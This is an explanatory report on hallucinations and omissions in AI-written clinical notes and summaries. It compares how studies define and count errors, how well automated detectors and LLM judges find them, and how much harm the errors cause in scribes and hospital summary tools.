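The products treated a withdrawn remark as the final decision, an error that Fox and colleagues could not place in any published category. The doctor did mention the splint, so it is not an invention, and they did not consider it a negation error either. This report classes it as "changed status" because the note presents a proposal as a completed treatment. An automatic check that only searched the transcript for "thumb spica" would find the words and pass the note. The evidence comes from a single consultation, so it shows that the error can happen but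 not how often.

### Omissions, misheard words and errors in the record

When a note omits something, the reader has no statement to check. In one consultation, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note gave the resulting advice without the diagnosis, so a reader would not know what the advice was for. Fox and colleagues found this pattern in only one product, in both of its templates, and suspect that the format of its notes is the cause.

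A few words can determine whether an error is an omission or a hallucination. If a patient reports a penicillin allergy and the note has no allergy entry, the model has omitted a fact. If the note reads "no known allergies", the model has hallucinated a statement that the source contradicts. Automated graders can confuse the two. Fox and colleagues cite a test by Britain's medicines regulator in which a generative model grading radiology summaries treated omissions as unsupported content, while radiologists distinguished between them.

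A scribe usually converts speech to text before a language model writes the note, and either step can introduce errors. One product, working from audio, replaced Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, with cetirizine, an antihistamine taken by mouth. The names sound alike, so the error may well have come from speech recognition. If the transcript already contained "cetirizine", the language model was faithful to its source and did not hallucinate. The patient's record is wrong either way, but the developer would need to fix a different component. Speech recognition cannot explain the "Thumb spica applied" error, because that product had received a written transcript.

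Repeating an error already in the record, such as an outdated plan to continue heparin, is not a hallucination either. Zhang and colleagues told their model not to correct errors in the discharge summaries. This makes sense for extraction, because a silent correction would hide the conflict from the doctor who needs to resolve it.

### When is an inference a hallucination?

Doctors reword what patients say in their notes. They may write "postprandial pain" for "pain after I eat", or "lisinopril" when the patient says "Zestril", a brand name for the same drug. *Beyond Literal Summarization* argues that a checker should accept such changes, along with reasonable clinical inferences. The paper comes from Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software and has a commercial interest in what checkers accept.

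One scheme sorts statements into five tiers: direct statements, paraphrases (including brand names), reasonable inferences, speculation and contradictions. Only the last two count as hallucinations. Relabelling inferences as supported sharply lowers the measured hallucination rate, so published figures depend heavily on where a study draws the line.

The paper illustrates its argument with a patient who has had burning stomach pain for three weeks and has taken ibuprofen, which can cause ulcers, almost daily for six months. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to reduce stomach acid and orders a test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that causes ulcers. The doctor never names a diagnosis, but the generated note lists peptic ulcer disease. Because the patient is allergic to penicillin, the note also proposes a penicillin-free antibiotic treatment if the test is positive. A strictly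 literal checker would flag both statements. According to the paper, penalising them would push developers to suppress useful reasoning, leaving notes less complete.

This argument is convincing for paraphrases, which add no new information, and the note would be less useful without the warning about penicillin. But readers need to know which statements record what someone said or observed and which are conclusions, and the paper's sample note does not distinguish them. The note's objective section begins "Alert, in no acute distress", although the only examination in the transcript is of the abdomen. The paper accepts the phrase as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs (pulse, blood pressure and so on), but the transcript contains no vital signs.

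Other details in the sample note are also unsupported. It gives the patient's age as 54, which does not appear in the transcript. It also records a "15 pack-year" smoking history, but the patient said only that they had smoked for about fifteen years. Pack-years are packs smoked per day multiplied by years of smoking, so the figure assumes a pack a day. The note also states the diagnosis with more certainty than the paper's example of an acceptable inference, "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease). It lists the disease without "likely", before any test result is available.

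Zhang and colleagues take the opposite position, counting any diagnosis or cause that the source does not state as an unwarranted inference. That is the safer rule for extraction, where the next program or reader will treat each item as a fact from the record. For a draft note, a reasonable compromise would be to allow inferences in the assessment if they are marked as the software's suggestions, but none in the examination findings. The distinction can also have legal consequences. Fox and colleagues report that Australia classes a scribe as a medical device if it generates a diagnosis the clinician did not state, but not if it only transcribes.

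### Why type matters more than count

Counting hallucinations gives an invented reference the same weight as an invented treatment. Allaf and Ozcan tested how much this matters by sorting errors by what a clinician might do as a result. In their study, five models each answered the same 100 questions from memory, rather than summarising records. Of these questions, 45 contained something made up, such as a bracket system that does not exist.

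| Possible consequence | Example | Share of 500 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Could change treatment | Details of a treatment protocol that does not exist | 13.0% |
| Could waste time or money | Specifications of an appliance that does not exist | 19.6% |
| Makes checking harder | A reference that nobody can find | 84.0% |
| Any hallucination | | 89.8% |

Some answers fall into more than one row. Nearly nine in ten answers contained a hallucination, but only about one in eight contained one that could change treatment.

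The models also differed less in errors that could change treatment than in hallucinations overall. The share of answers with any hallucination ranged from 73% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Llama 3.3, but the share with errors that could change treatment ranged only from 10% to 16%, and the study could not reliably separate any two models on that measure. Much of the overall gap came from references, so choosing a model by its overall rate would mostly have meant choosing the one that cited less. Llama 3.3 gave 10.8 references per answer, nearly half of them untraceable, while Claude Opus 4.5 gave 3.0, about a sixth of them untraceable.

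The exact figures depend on how the researchers defined the severity levels. Under other plausible definitions, the total number of errors was between about two and eight times the number of serious ones. The made-up premises also raised the figures, since only 1.8% of answers to questions without one contained a treatment-changing error. The ratio should not be applied to clinical notes, because a summary of a hospital stay rarely cites papers and so rarely contains citation errors, the most common minor error in this study.

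Fox and colleagues' results suggest that the type of error matters in notes as well. They graded a finding as critical if it would plausibly affect a patient's safety or what a clinician does. Of the 44 findings in which a scribe turned a relative time such as "yesterday" into a calendar date, 12 were critical, compared with 44 of the 46 in which it recorded a plan or an option as done. The subject of the error matters too. Zhang and colleagues, who worked with psychiatric records, warn that a wrong or invented event involving self-harm or the timing of medication is far more dangerous than a misdated laboratory value.

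## How are hallucinations counted, and why do published rates disagree?

Published error rates for AI-written clinical notes range from 1.47% to 96.5%. The lowest is the percentage of sentences that contained hallucinations, while the highest is the percentage of notes that contained anything a reviewer might want corrected. *Advancing Knowledge in Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of AI summaries of patient records. Half analysed errors, but their definitions and methods varied widely.

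### Clinicians marking errors

The most direct way to count hallucinations is to give clinicians the source text and the output, and ask them to mark whatever the source does not support. They need written rules for this. In the protocol of *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), annotators mark the wrong words in a summary and label each error as unsupported, contradicted or incorrect. They may check facts about the patient only against the hospital's narrative of the stay, because checking every note and test result would take too long. A true fact that appears only in the laboratory results therefore counts as a hallucination, but general advice, such as taking medicines as prescribed, does not.

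Clinicians often disagree about what is an error. Fox and colleagues, who studied three AI scribes, cite a test in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clinicians may also miss errors. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's study in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes.

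A quicker method is to ask one question about the whole note. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, had reviewers record hallucination as present or absent, so a note with one invented detail counted the same as a note with five. Most of the team worked at Suki, which sells an AI scribe. They reported very high agreement between reviewers on this question (0.94 out of 1). That is hard to reconcile with Suki's *The broken ruler*, a company blog post, which describes two reviewers who agreed no better than chance on the same note, and not at all on made-up or incorrect facts. According to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows*, Suki's researchers now argue that PDQI-9, the quality scale that Palm and colleagues adapted, can miss significant errors and omissions.

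### Checking one claim at a time

A sentence can contain both a correct fact and a wrong one, so many studies split the output into claims that each state one fact, then check every claim against the source. *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (BN, Shing and colleagues, 2025) splits "Patient is a 35-year-old male with hypertension" into three claims, one each for the age, the sex and the high blood pressure.

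The choice of unit can greatly change the rate. Suppose a model summarises the invented note as "No chest pain. Father had a heart attack at 52. Continues metoprolol 25 mg and starts bisoprolol 2.5 mg." The only error is "continues", because the patient has stopped metoprolol.

| Unit | Wrong | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Sentences | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Claims, if each dose stays with its drug | 1 of 5 | 20% |
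| Claims, if each dose is a separate claim | 1 of 7 | 14% |

A per-claim hallucination rate depends on how finely the software splits the text. BN and colleagues found that models told to extract single facts often failed to do so, which led to undercounting.

### Automatic checks

Researchers can automate the checking with an *entailment model*, a classifier, usually a fine-tuned encoder, that takes a passage and a claim and estimates whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Given the passage "Metoprolol 25 mg stopped last week" and the claim "continues metoprolol", it should output contradiction. Consultations are harder than this example because patients use everyday words, the note uses medical ones, and the evidence for one claim may be spread over several exchanges.

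An *LLM judge* is a generative model that receives the source text, the output and a set of instructions, then lists the errors or gives a score. It can recognise when the output rewords the source and needs no labelled examples, but its results depend heavily on the instructions.

*Word-overlap scores* are older and cheaper. ROUGE-1, for instance, compares the output with a reference summary, usually one written by a person, and calculates an F1 from the words they share. Suppose the reference is "Metoprolol stopped last week, start bisoprolol":

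| Output | Correct? | Shared words | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Metoprolol continued last week, start bisoprolol" | No | 5 | 0.83 |
| "Begin bisoprolol; metoprolol discontinued the previous week" | Yes | 3 | 0.46 |

The wrong summary gets the higher score because ROUGE weights "stopped" the same as any other word and gives no credit for synonyms. BERTScore compares an encoder's representations of the words instead of their spelling. This helps with synonyms, but "stopped" and "continued" appear in similar contexts, so their representations can also be similar.

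The reference may also be wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the scribe study, audited 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections against their transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy. The averages were 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other, and missing facts were the most common problem. A scribe that correctly recorded a fact missing from the reference would be scored as making an error.

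### How well do detectors work on medical summaries?

BN and colleagues at Amazon tested whether detectors developed for general text also work on consultation notes. To get notes with a known number of hallucinations, they edited the transcripts and left the notes unchanged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote each transcript to remove a chosen number of facts. If the patient no longer mentions knee pain, "knee pain" in the note becomes a hallucination. Medical scribes then checked the 570 edited transcripts and corrected fewer than one line in each on average. For a second dataset, four models wrote notes in the ordinary way and scribes labelled the errors.

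If a detector works, its score should rise or fall steadily with the number of errors. The table shows the strength of this correlation, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

| Method | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (shared words) | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| BERTScore (similar words) | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| FactCC (entailment) | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| AlignScore (entailment) | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| FENICE (claims plus entailment) | 0.45 | 0.10 |
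| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked for a count | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Facts from both texts, matched by Claude | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Facts from both texts, matched by BioBERT | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The detector FENICE did best on planted errors but poorly on natural ones, so success on planted errors is weak evidence that a detector will work in practice. The best methods for natural errors had Claude list the facts in the transcript and in the note, then matched the two lists. For the matching step, the small encoder BioBERT did as well as Claude.

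Even at the best correlation, 0.37, a detector's score accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the number of errors (0.37² ≈ 0.14), which is too little to rely on for a single note. BN and colleagues also ignored the sign of each correlation, so a detector whose score moved in the wrong direction would still get credit.

The methods in this test date from 2024 or earlier, and newer checkers are probably better. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in generated hospital summaries. That figure is less impressive if most of the statements were correct, because a checker that approved everything would then agree with them most of the time.

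LLM judges are much worse at noticing omissions than at noticing added or altered facts. For their companion paper, Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, and tested whether eight versions of an LLM judge gave the flawed note the lower score. On a measure where guessing scores 0.50, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Rewording the instructions did not solve the problem. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped, but the more sensitive of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

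### From sentences to notes

The 1.47% at the start of this section is the share of sentences in which Asgari and colleagues found a hallucination. A hospital may be more interested in how many notes are affected. Suppose a note has 20 sentences and an error in one has no bearing on the others. The probability that all 20 are free of hallucinations is 0.9853²⁰, or about 0.74, so the share of notes with at least one hallucination is

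1 − 0.9853²⁰ ≈ 0.26

The same rate per sentence would affect about 45% of 40-sentence notes.

The assumption of independence is doubtful because several errors can have one cause. A poor recording can lead to several wrong statements, and a model that treats a telephone call as a physical examination may invent a whole section. A single misunderstanding could also easily produce two or three wrong sentences because notes repeat facts. In the corrected reference notes of the companion paper, 32% of the facts Fox and colleagues mapped appeared in more than one place.

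If errors cluster like this, they affect fewer notes. A 20-sentence note has 20 × 0.0147 = 0.294 wrong sentences on average. About 29% of notes would have an error if no note had more than one wrong sentence, but only about 10% would if every affected note had three. The 26% figure is close to the maximum, so the real share could be much lower.

Some published rates are based on units other than sentences or notes. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MHB*, report a hallucination rate of 29.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet, the best model they tested. This is the share of grading criteria the model failed on questions designed to provoke hallucinations, so it cannot be compared with the 26% above.

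### How Fox and colleagues counted

The scribe study shows how many decisions go into a single rate. Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes. Of these, 57 were recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American clinic visits, and the team wrote the other 40. One product wrote each note in two formats, and the total came to 565 notes. The count had three stages:

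1. Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular type of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors.
2. The same model rated the importance of each candidate, and the team dropped those with a low rating. This left 5,898.
3. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each compared the remaining candidates with the full note and transcript and tried to refute them. When they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided. In the end, 618 candidates survived.

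These 618 findings came from 177 notes, so 31.3% of notes had at least one verified error (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). This rate includes errors other than hallucinations, since 23% of the findings were omissions and another 7% were irrelevant or misplaced text.

The rate also depends on the test conditions. The scribes had no patient records, which might have supplied names and dates in a real clinic. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%. The rate was 43.4% for the British consultations but 13.5% for one set of scenarios the team wrote, so a different mix of consultations would have produced a different overall rate.

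The errors were clustered, which is consistent with the argument about independence. There were 1.09 findings per note on average, but more than half the notes had none and one had 18. If the findings had been scattered at random, about 67% of notes would have had at least one, rather than fewer than half. Part of this difference is due to double counting, since several searches could report the same error. Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. If those errors had been scattered at random, they would still have affected about 37% of notes, but only 31.3% were affected.

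### The effect of the review instruction

Fox and colleagues then measured how much the result depended on their own instructions. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review them again with the same evidence and settings, changing only the instruction. The original instruction told the model to refute a candidate "if at all defensible" and to reject it when uncertain. The new one told it to accept a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected, even if the point was minor or arguable.

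| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates accepted | Notes with an accepted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Refute if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Refute if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 deciding splits | Refute if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Accept if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

With the new instruction, Claude accepted 902 candidates that it had previously rejected and rejected none that it had previously accepted. The choice of model also mattered, since GPT-5.5 alone flagged twice as many notes as Claude alone under the original instruction. Combining the two models made little difference to the total.

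The instruction also changed which errors counted. The panel accepted 4.3% of the sampled candidates about text under the wrong heading, whereas Claude with the new instruction accepted 88.5%. The panel's acceptance rate was 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. With the new instruction, Claude's was 1.2 times as high, and the two worst scribes swapped ranks.

Studies disagree about what share of errors are omissions. Fox and colleagues found 23%, while three earlier audits they cite found 54% to 86%. The review method Fox and colleagues used may help explain the difference. Their panel accepted 24.6% of the candidate fabrications but only 6.1% of the candidate omissions. A reviewer told to refute a candidate omission can often argue that the missing fact was unimportant or did not belong in the note, and the panel also rejected omissions if the fact appeared anywhere else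 in the note. Differences between the products and consultations may have contributed as well. The results are closer when studies report the share of notes containing an omission. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, and an earlier pilot in which doctors checked their own AI-drafted notes found them in 18%.

### The clinicians' checks, and who did the study

Two clinicians checked samples of the results without knowing which candidates the panel had accepted. Sebastian Fox, the lead author and a doctor, upheld 20 of 21 accepted findings. A clinician with no other role in the study upheld 12 of 12. The samples also included 13 candidates that the panel had rated as important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be real errors.

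This suggests that few of the 618 findings are false alarms and that the strict count misses real errors. The evidence is limited, because the two clinicians may have been inclined to agree with anything flagged. They accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, and the samples contained no deliberately false items. The 13 rejected candidates also came from those the panel considered important, so they do not represent everything it rejected.

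The study comes from Composo, where Fox is chief executive. The company sells software for evaluating businesses' AI applications, according to Maginative's *Composo Secures $2M to Help Enterprises Evaluate AI Applications*. ZenML's *LLMOps database* describes Composo as having a particular focus on healthcare, and its case study is about AI scribes. Composo could therefore benefit if hospitals conclude that scribes need independent evaluation. Fox and colleagues disclose this interest and say they did not use their own commercial products for the measurements. They published their prompts, verdicts and findings, but not the scribes' notes, so others can repeat the method but cannot fully check the original results.

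### Counting inferences as supported

Whether clinical inferences count as hallucinations can change a rate almost as much. For *Beyond Literal Summarization*, the documentation company Augnito had an LLM judge check notes from 100 consultations. When the judge flagged every claim that the transcript did not state explicitly, the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. When Augnito told it to accept reasonable medical inferences, the rate on the same notes fell to 9.1%. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

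Besides using a different definition, the revised judge could look up drug names and medical terms in reference databases, and it compared each claim with facts from every section of the note's format, which the literal judge did not do. Some of the drop may therefore come from better checking, such as matching brand names to generic ones. The revised judge's average was similar to the human annotators', which is encouraging, but they may not have flagged the same claims.

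### What a rate must state to be comparable

NHS England requires organisations that adopt AI scribes to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but Fox and colleagues point out that its guidance sets no standard for measuring it. A supplier should at least state whether the rate is per note, sentence or claim, who or what reviewed the output, and how the reviewer judged inferences and doubtful cases. If the reviewer was a model, the buyer should also ask for the exact instructions it was given.

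Anyone reporting a rate should specify which errors they considered serious enough to count. Fox and colleagues give the example of a vendor that reported capturing 90.2% of relevant information but treated only major or critical gaps as failures. Severity grades also need written definitions. In the companion paper, two models graded the importance of the same details without a guide and agreed only slightly more than chance (0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Fox and colleagues gave two models a written guide and got agreement of 0.66, although they used a different pair of models and a larger set of details.

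A rate for AI notes also needs a human-written baseline, because doctors make unsupported statements too. Palm and colleagues had specialists write notes from recordings of 97 real visits and compared them with notes that Suki's scribe wrote from the same recordings. Reviewers who did not know which was which marked hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the doctors' notes. The difference of 11 percentage points is much smaller than the 31% alone would suggest. The doctors had not met the patients, and a single doctor wrote all the notes for each specialty, so the 20% may not reflect ordinary practice. Fox and colleagues did not include human-written notes, so we cannot tell from their 31.3% whether the scribes were more or less accurate than doctors.

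## How often do hallucinations reach clinical documents, and how much harm do they do?

A hallucination in an AI draft usually harms a patient only if the doctor who signs the note misses it and someone later acts on it. Most studies examine only the draft. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of AI summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies, of which only one analysed the risk to patients. Studies that consider harm mostly ask doctors to rate the harm an error could have caused, and very few look at what happened to patients.

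### Early results with GPT-4

Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences across 450 notes based on mock consultations. They tested 18 combinations of prompt and workflow on 25 consultations each. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and looked for relevant information the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

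| | Sentences checked | With an error | With a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 (notes) | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44% of errors) |
| Omissions | 49,590 (transcripts) | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (16.7% of errors) |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to affect a patient's care. This holds for each error taken individually, but omissions were so common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. On average, there was about one major hallucination for every five notes and about two major omissions for every three.

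The overall rate also mixes good set-ups with bad ones. In one of the 18 set-ups, GPT-4 listed the facts in the transcript before writing the note, and it produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the study's total. The two best set-ups produced one and two major hallucinations in 25 notes each, and the one with two had no major omissions.

All the authors worked for Tortus AI, and the first prompts they tested came from the company's own product. They say their best set-ups made fewer errors than people do, citing an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. The comparison favours the software, because different reviewers counted the human errors and the team chose its best set-ups after seeing how they performed. Testing those set-ups on new consultations would have been fairer.

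Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, randomly selected 100 real visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. They had GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 summarise the doctor's note from each visit, with a prompt that told the models not to add anything not in the note. Two trainee emergency doctors then checked each summary.

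| Share of summaries that | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| contradicted the note or misstated a fact | 36% | 10% |
| added something the note did not contain | 64% | 42% |
| left out relevant information | 50% | 47% |
| had no errors | 10% | 33% |

Williams and colleagues use "hallucination" only for the errors in the second row. A statement that contradicts the note is also unsupported by it, so under the broader definition 42% to 52% of GPT-4's summaries contained a hallucination, depending on how many had both kinds of error. GPT-4 contradicted the note much less often than the older model but left out relevant information almost as often.

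The largest group of GPT-4's hallucinations, 15 of 48, came from gaps in the records. The hospital had used software to remove identifying details and protect patients' privacy, but the software sometimes removed ordinary words too. GPT-4 filled in the gaps, in one case with "headache". Live records do not have these gaps, so the 42% is probably too high for ordinary use. The next largest group, 11 invented follow-up appointments with specialists, would be just as possible in a working hospital. The specialists included a rheumatologist and a neurologist who were not in the note.

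One senior emergency doctor scored each of GPT-4's errors for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The average was 0.57. Hallucinations averaged 0.42 and omissions 0.67, but the most dangerous error was a hallucination. Privacy software had removed part of a migraine patient's note, and GPT-4 wrote that the patient had vertigo, "likely due to a stroke". The doctor scored this error 6. The average can be low even when a few errors are this severe, and those are the errors a hospital most needs to know about.

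The two studies seem to disagree about whether hallucinations are worse than omissions, but differences in how they counted may explain much of this. Asgari and colleagues counted every relevant sentence of conversation missing from the note, including many small details. Many of the hallucinations in the San Francisco study were routine advice, such as when to return to the emergency department, and adding such advice seldom does harm.

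Both studies used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so their rates are dated. Newer models may do much better or fail in other ways.

### Later studies and products in use

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot with real patients at UC Davis Health in California. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. They rated 356 of the drafts themselves, usually on the day of the visit, and found hallucinations in 11.5% of them.

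The survey had a separate category for things that someone said but the scribe recorded wrongly. One draft, for example, attributed a spouse's anxiety drug to the patient. These errors appeared in 9.3% of drafts. Many would also count as hallucinations under the broader definition, which would put the hallucination rate between 11.5% and 20.8%.

The doctors also rated each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk). Nine drafts, or 2.5%, had a hallucination rated 4 or 5. Counting all types of error, 19 drafts, or 5.3%, had an error with one of those ratings. Errors rated 4 included a false statement that a patient had diabetes and an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain that was not part of the doctor's plan. One error rated 5 was an incorrect instruction to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. If the 2.5% rate held for all 7,545 drafts over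 the two months, about 190 would have contained a hallucination this serious.

These ratings have weaknesses. The doctors had volunteered for the pilot, and most rated fewer drafts than the organisers had asked for. They also worked from memory instead of a recording, so they could easily have missed a small invented detail.

A noisy clinic can also cause errors. In *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, six of 68 AI notes from an orthopaedic clinic scored 3 or less out of 5 because of critical inaccuracies. In five of those six, the software had treated background speech as part of the consultation.

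Some products summarise the existing record instead of a conversation. Bodanki and colleagues (2026) evaluated one of these, Epic IP Insights, in a group of seven American hospitals. The tool works inside Epic's health record software. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the team used an automated detector to split 671 summaries into 40,452 small claims, and it flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations. The average summary had about 60 claims, of which about seven were flagged.

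The reliability of that figure depends on the detector, which agreed with doctors on 96.95% of claims. A 3% error rate matters when the result is only 12%. The true rate would be nearer 9% if all the disagreements were false alarms, and nearer 15% if they were all missed hallucinations. The doctors had also checked only 295 claims from five summaries, a small basis for judging the other 671. Yesil Science calls the flagged claims fabricated but doesn't grade their severity, so the 11.79% may include many harmless errors.

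Two other findings do not depend on the detector. On average, the tool used only 5.8% of the notes available for a patient. Some of this may be harmless because hospital notes often repeat one another, but a summary cannot mention a drug change if the tool never used the note that records it. The tool also sometimes produced a second version of a summary. Only 37.9% of 385 such pairs had the same meaning, so two doctors looking up the same patient could read different accounts.

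In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested open models on the narrower task of answering individual questions about a patient. They used the records of 183 patients who had been screened or treated for breast cancer. The 1,664 questions included which breast had the tumour and whether the patient had drug treatment before surgery. The best model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, got 95.3% right according to an automatic grader.

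A cancer specialist then reviewed the 78 answers that the grader had marked wrong:

- 15 were correct after all.
- 15 had errors that did not matter clinically.
- 48 had clinically significant errors, which is 2.9% of all answers.

That is roughly one significant error for every four patients. Some of these answers may have missed a fact in the record instead of stating something unsupported, so the 2.9% error rate may include errors that aren't hallucinations.

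It may also be too low. The specialist did not review the answers that the grader had passed. The researchers had also dropped the 12.6% of original questions for which the specialist who wrote the reference answers gave a different answer two months later. Those questions were probably among the hardest.

The wording of a question sometimes mattered as well. Saukkoriipi and colleagues asked every question twice in different words. In 16 cases, one version got the right answer and the other got a clinically significant error, a difference that a doctor who asks only once would not see.

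### How many of the errors are serious?

The severity grades allow a rough comparison, although each study drew the line in a different place.

| Study | Unit | Any hallucination | Serious hallucination | Meaning of "serious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentence | 1.47% | 0.65% | Could change diagnosis or treatment |
| Williams and colleagues, GPT-4 | Summary | 42% | 1% | Could cause permanent harm |
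| Taylor and colleagues | Note | 11.5% | 2.5% | Rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for risk |
| Saukkoriipi and colleagues | Answer | 3.8% (any error) | 2.9% (any error) | Clinically significant |

Of the 100 emergency summaries, 42 contained a hallucination, but only one contained any that could do permanent harm. In the Finnish study, about three-quarters of the confirmed errors were significant. The difference in tasks probably explains much of this gap. A long summary can contain many small additions that nobody will act on, whereas a wrong answer about whether a cancer has spread almost always matters. A low error rate is therefore less reassuring for software that extracts a few important facts than for software that writes a long narrative.

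### Are doctors' own notes any better?

Doctors also write things that nobody said. Palm and colleagues' reviewers marked hallucinations in 31% of Suki's notes and 20% of the doctors' notes. They did not grade how serious the hallucinations were, so the difference could be mostly trivial details or include dangerous ones.

The same reviewers rated the AI notes slightly less accurate (3.98 out of 5, against 4.13 for the doctors' notes) and much less concise, but more thorough (4.22 against 3.80). Overall, they preferred the AI note in 47% of comparisons and the doctor's note in 39%. Readers may like a note for its completeness even when it contains more unsupported statements. This is a problem for any hospital that chooses a product by asking its doctors which notes they prefer.

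Other comparisons of human and AI notes are inconclusive. Asgari and colleagues had some of their own clinicians write notes from transcripts, and these contained slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's notes but fewer omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a larger study in which 30 blinded raters compared notes from eleven scribe products and eighteen people. The human notes scored higher on every aspect of quality, but the study used only five consultations, and quality scores are not counts of errors.

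AI did better on a task that involves searching a long record. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, studied the one-sentence summary that emergency doctors write of a patient's history and current problem. Emergency physicians compared an AI version with a doctor's version for 99 visits without knowing which was which. An earlier version of the paper, *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department*, reports that they preferred the AI sentence in 50.5% of cases and the doctor's in 38.4%. The AI sentences also scored higher for accuracy, while doctors sometimes left out key details.

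A model can process far more of a patient's notes than a busy doctor has time to read, but it loses that advantage when both work from the same short conversation. The human baseline therefore has to come from the same task the model performs. For AI scribes, the study by Palm and colleagues is still the best direct comparison of hallucinations, although it covered only one product.

### Do doctors catch the errors before signing?

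Hospitals and suppliers rely on the doctor's review to remove hallucinations. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of review at NYU Langone Health in New York. They took one summary by a doctor and one by a language model for each of 100 hospital stays. Trainee doctors read the patient's record for ten minutes and then had three minutes to improve each pair, without knowing which summary came from the model. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions.

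The trainees changed 31.5% of the text in the AI summaries and 44.8% in the doctors' summaries. After the edits, the senior doctors found the AI summaries more complete and about as concise, but they also found more confabulations (hallucinations) in them, a difference of about one point on a ten-point scale.

Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* links the result to automation bias, the tendency to trust polished AI output and overlook its mistakes. However, the trainees did not know which summaries came from the model, so trust in computers cannot easily explain what they did. The AI summaries may have contained more hallucinations, or their fluent prose may have given the trainees less reason to look for mistakes. If fluency is the cause, a "written by AI" label might help by giving readers a reason to be suspicious of fluent text. The three-minute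 limit was artificial, though, and some doctors would spend longer on a real summary.

In the UC Davis pilot, the scribe's supplier had data on how doctors edited 960 notes. Doctors changed 9% of the words in the median note and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another.

If doctors had chosen at random which notes to leave alone, the share of all notes with an untouched hallucination would be

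0.149 × 0.115 ≈ 0.017

or about one in 60. The real figure for unedited notes may be lower, because doctors have good reason to leave a correct draft alone. But a doctor can also correct the spelling of a name and miss an invented diagnosis two lines below, and the calculation leaves out every note of that kind. The percentage of words changed shows only that someone worked on the text. Changing "continues" to "stopped" corrects a dangerous error with a single word.

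Some errors are easy to catch because they make no sense. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes how Dutch cardiologists saw the stomach drug pantoprazole become "plantenzorg", which means plant care. Nebivolol, a beta-blocker, became a report that the patient was having no fun. The cardiologists also caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology note, after the patient had talked about a history of cancer. This last error is more worrying because the words are normal in a medical record and only the context makes them wrong. Reviewers tend to remove absurd errors first, so the errors left in signed notes are likely to be plausible.

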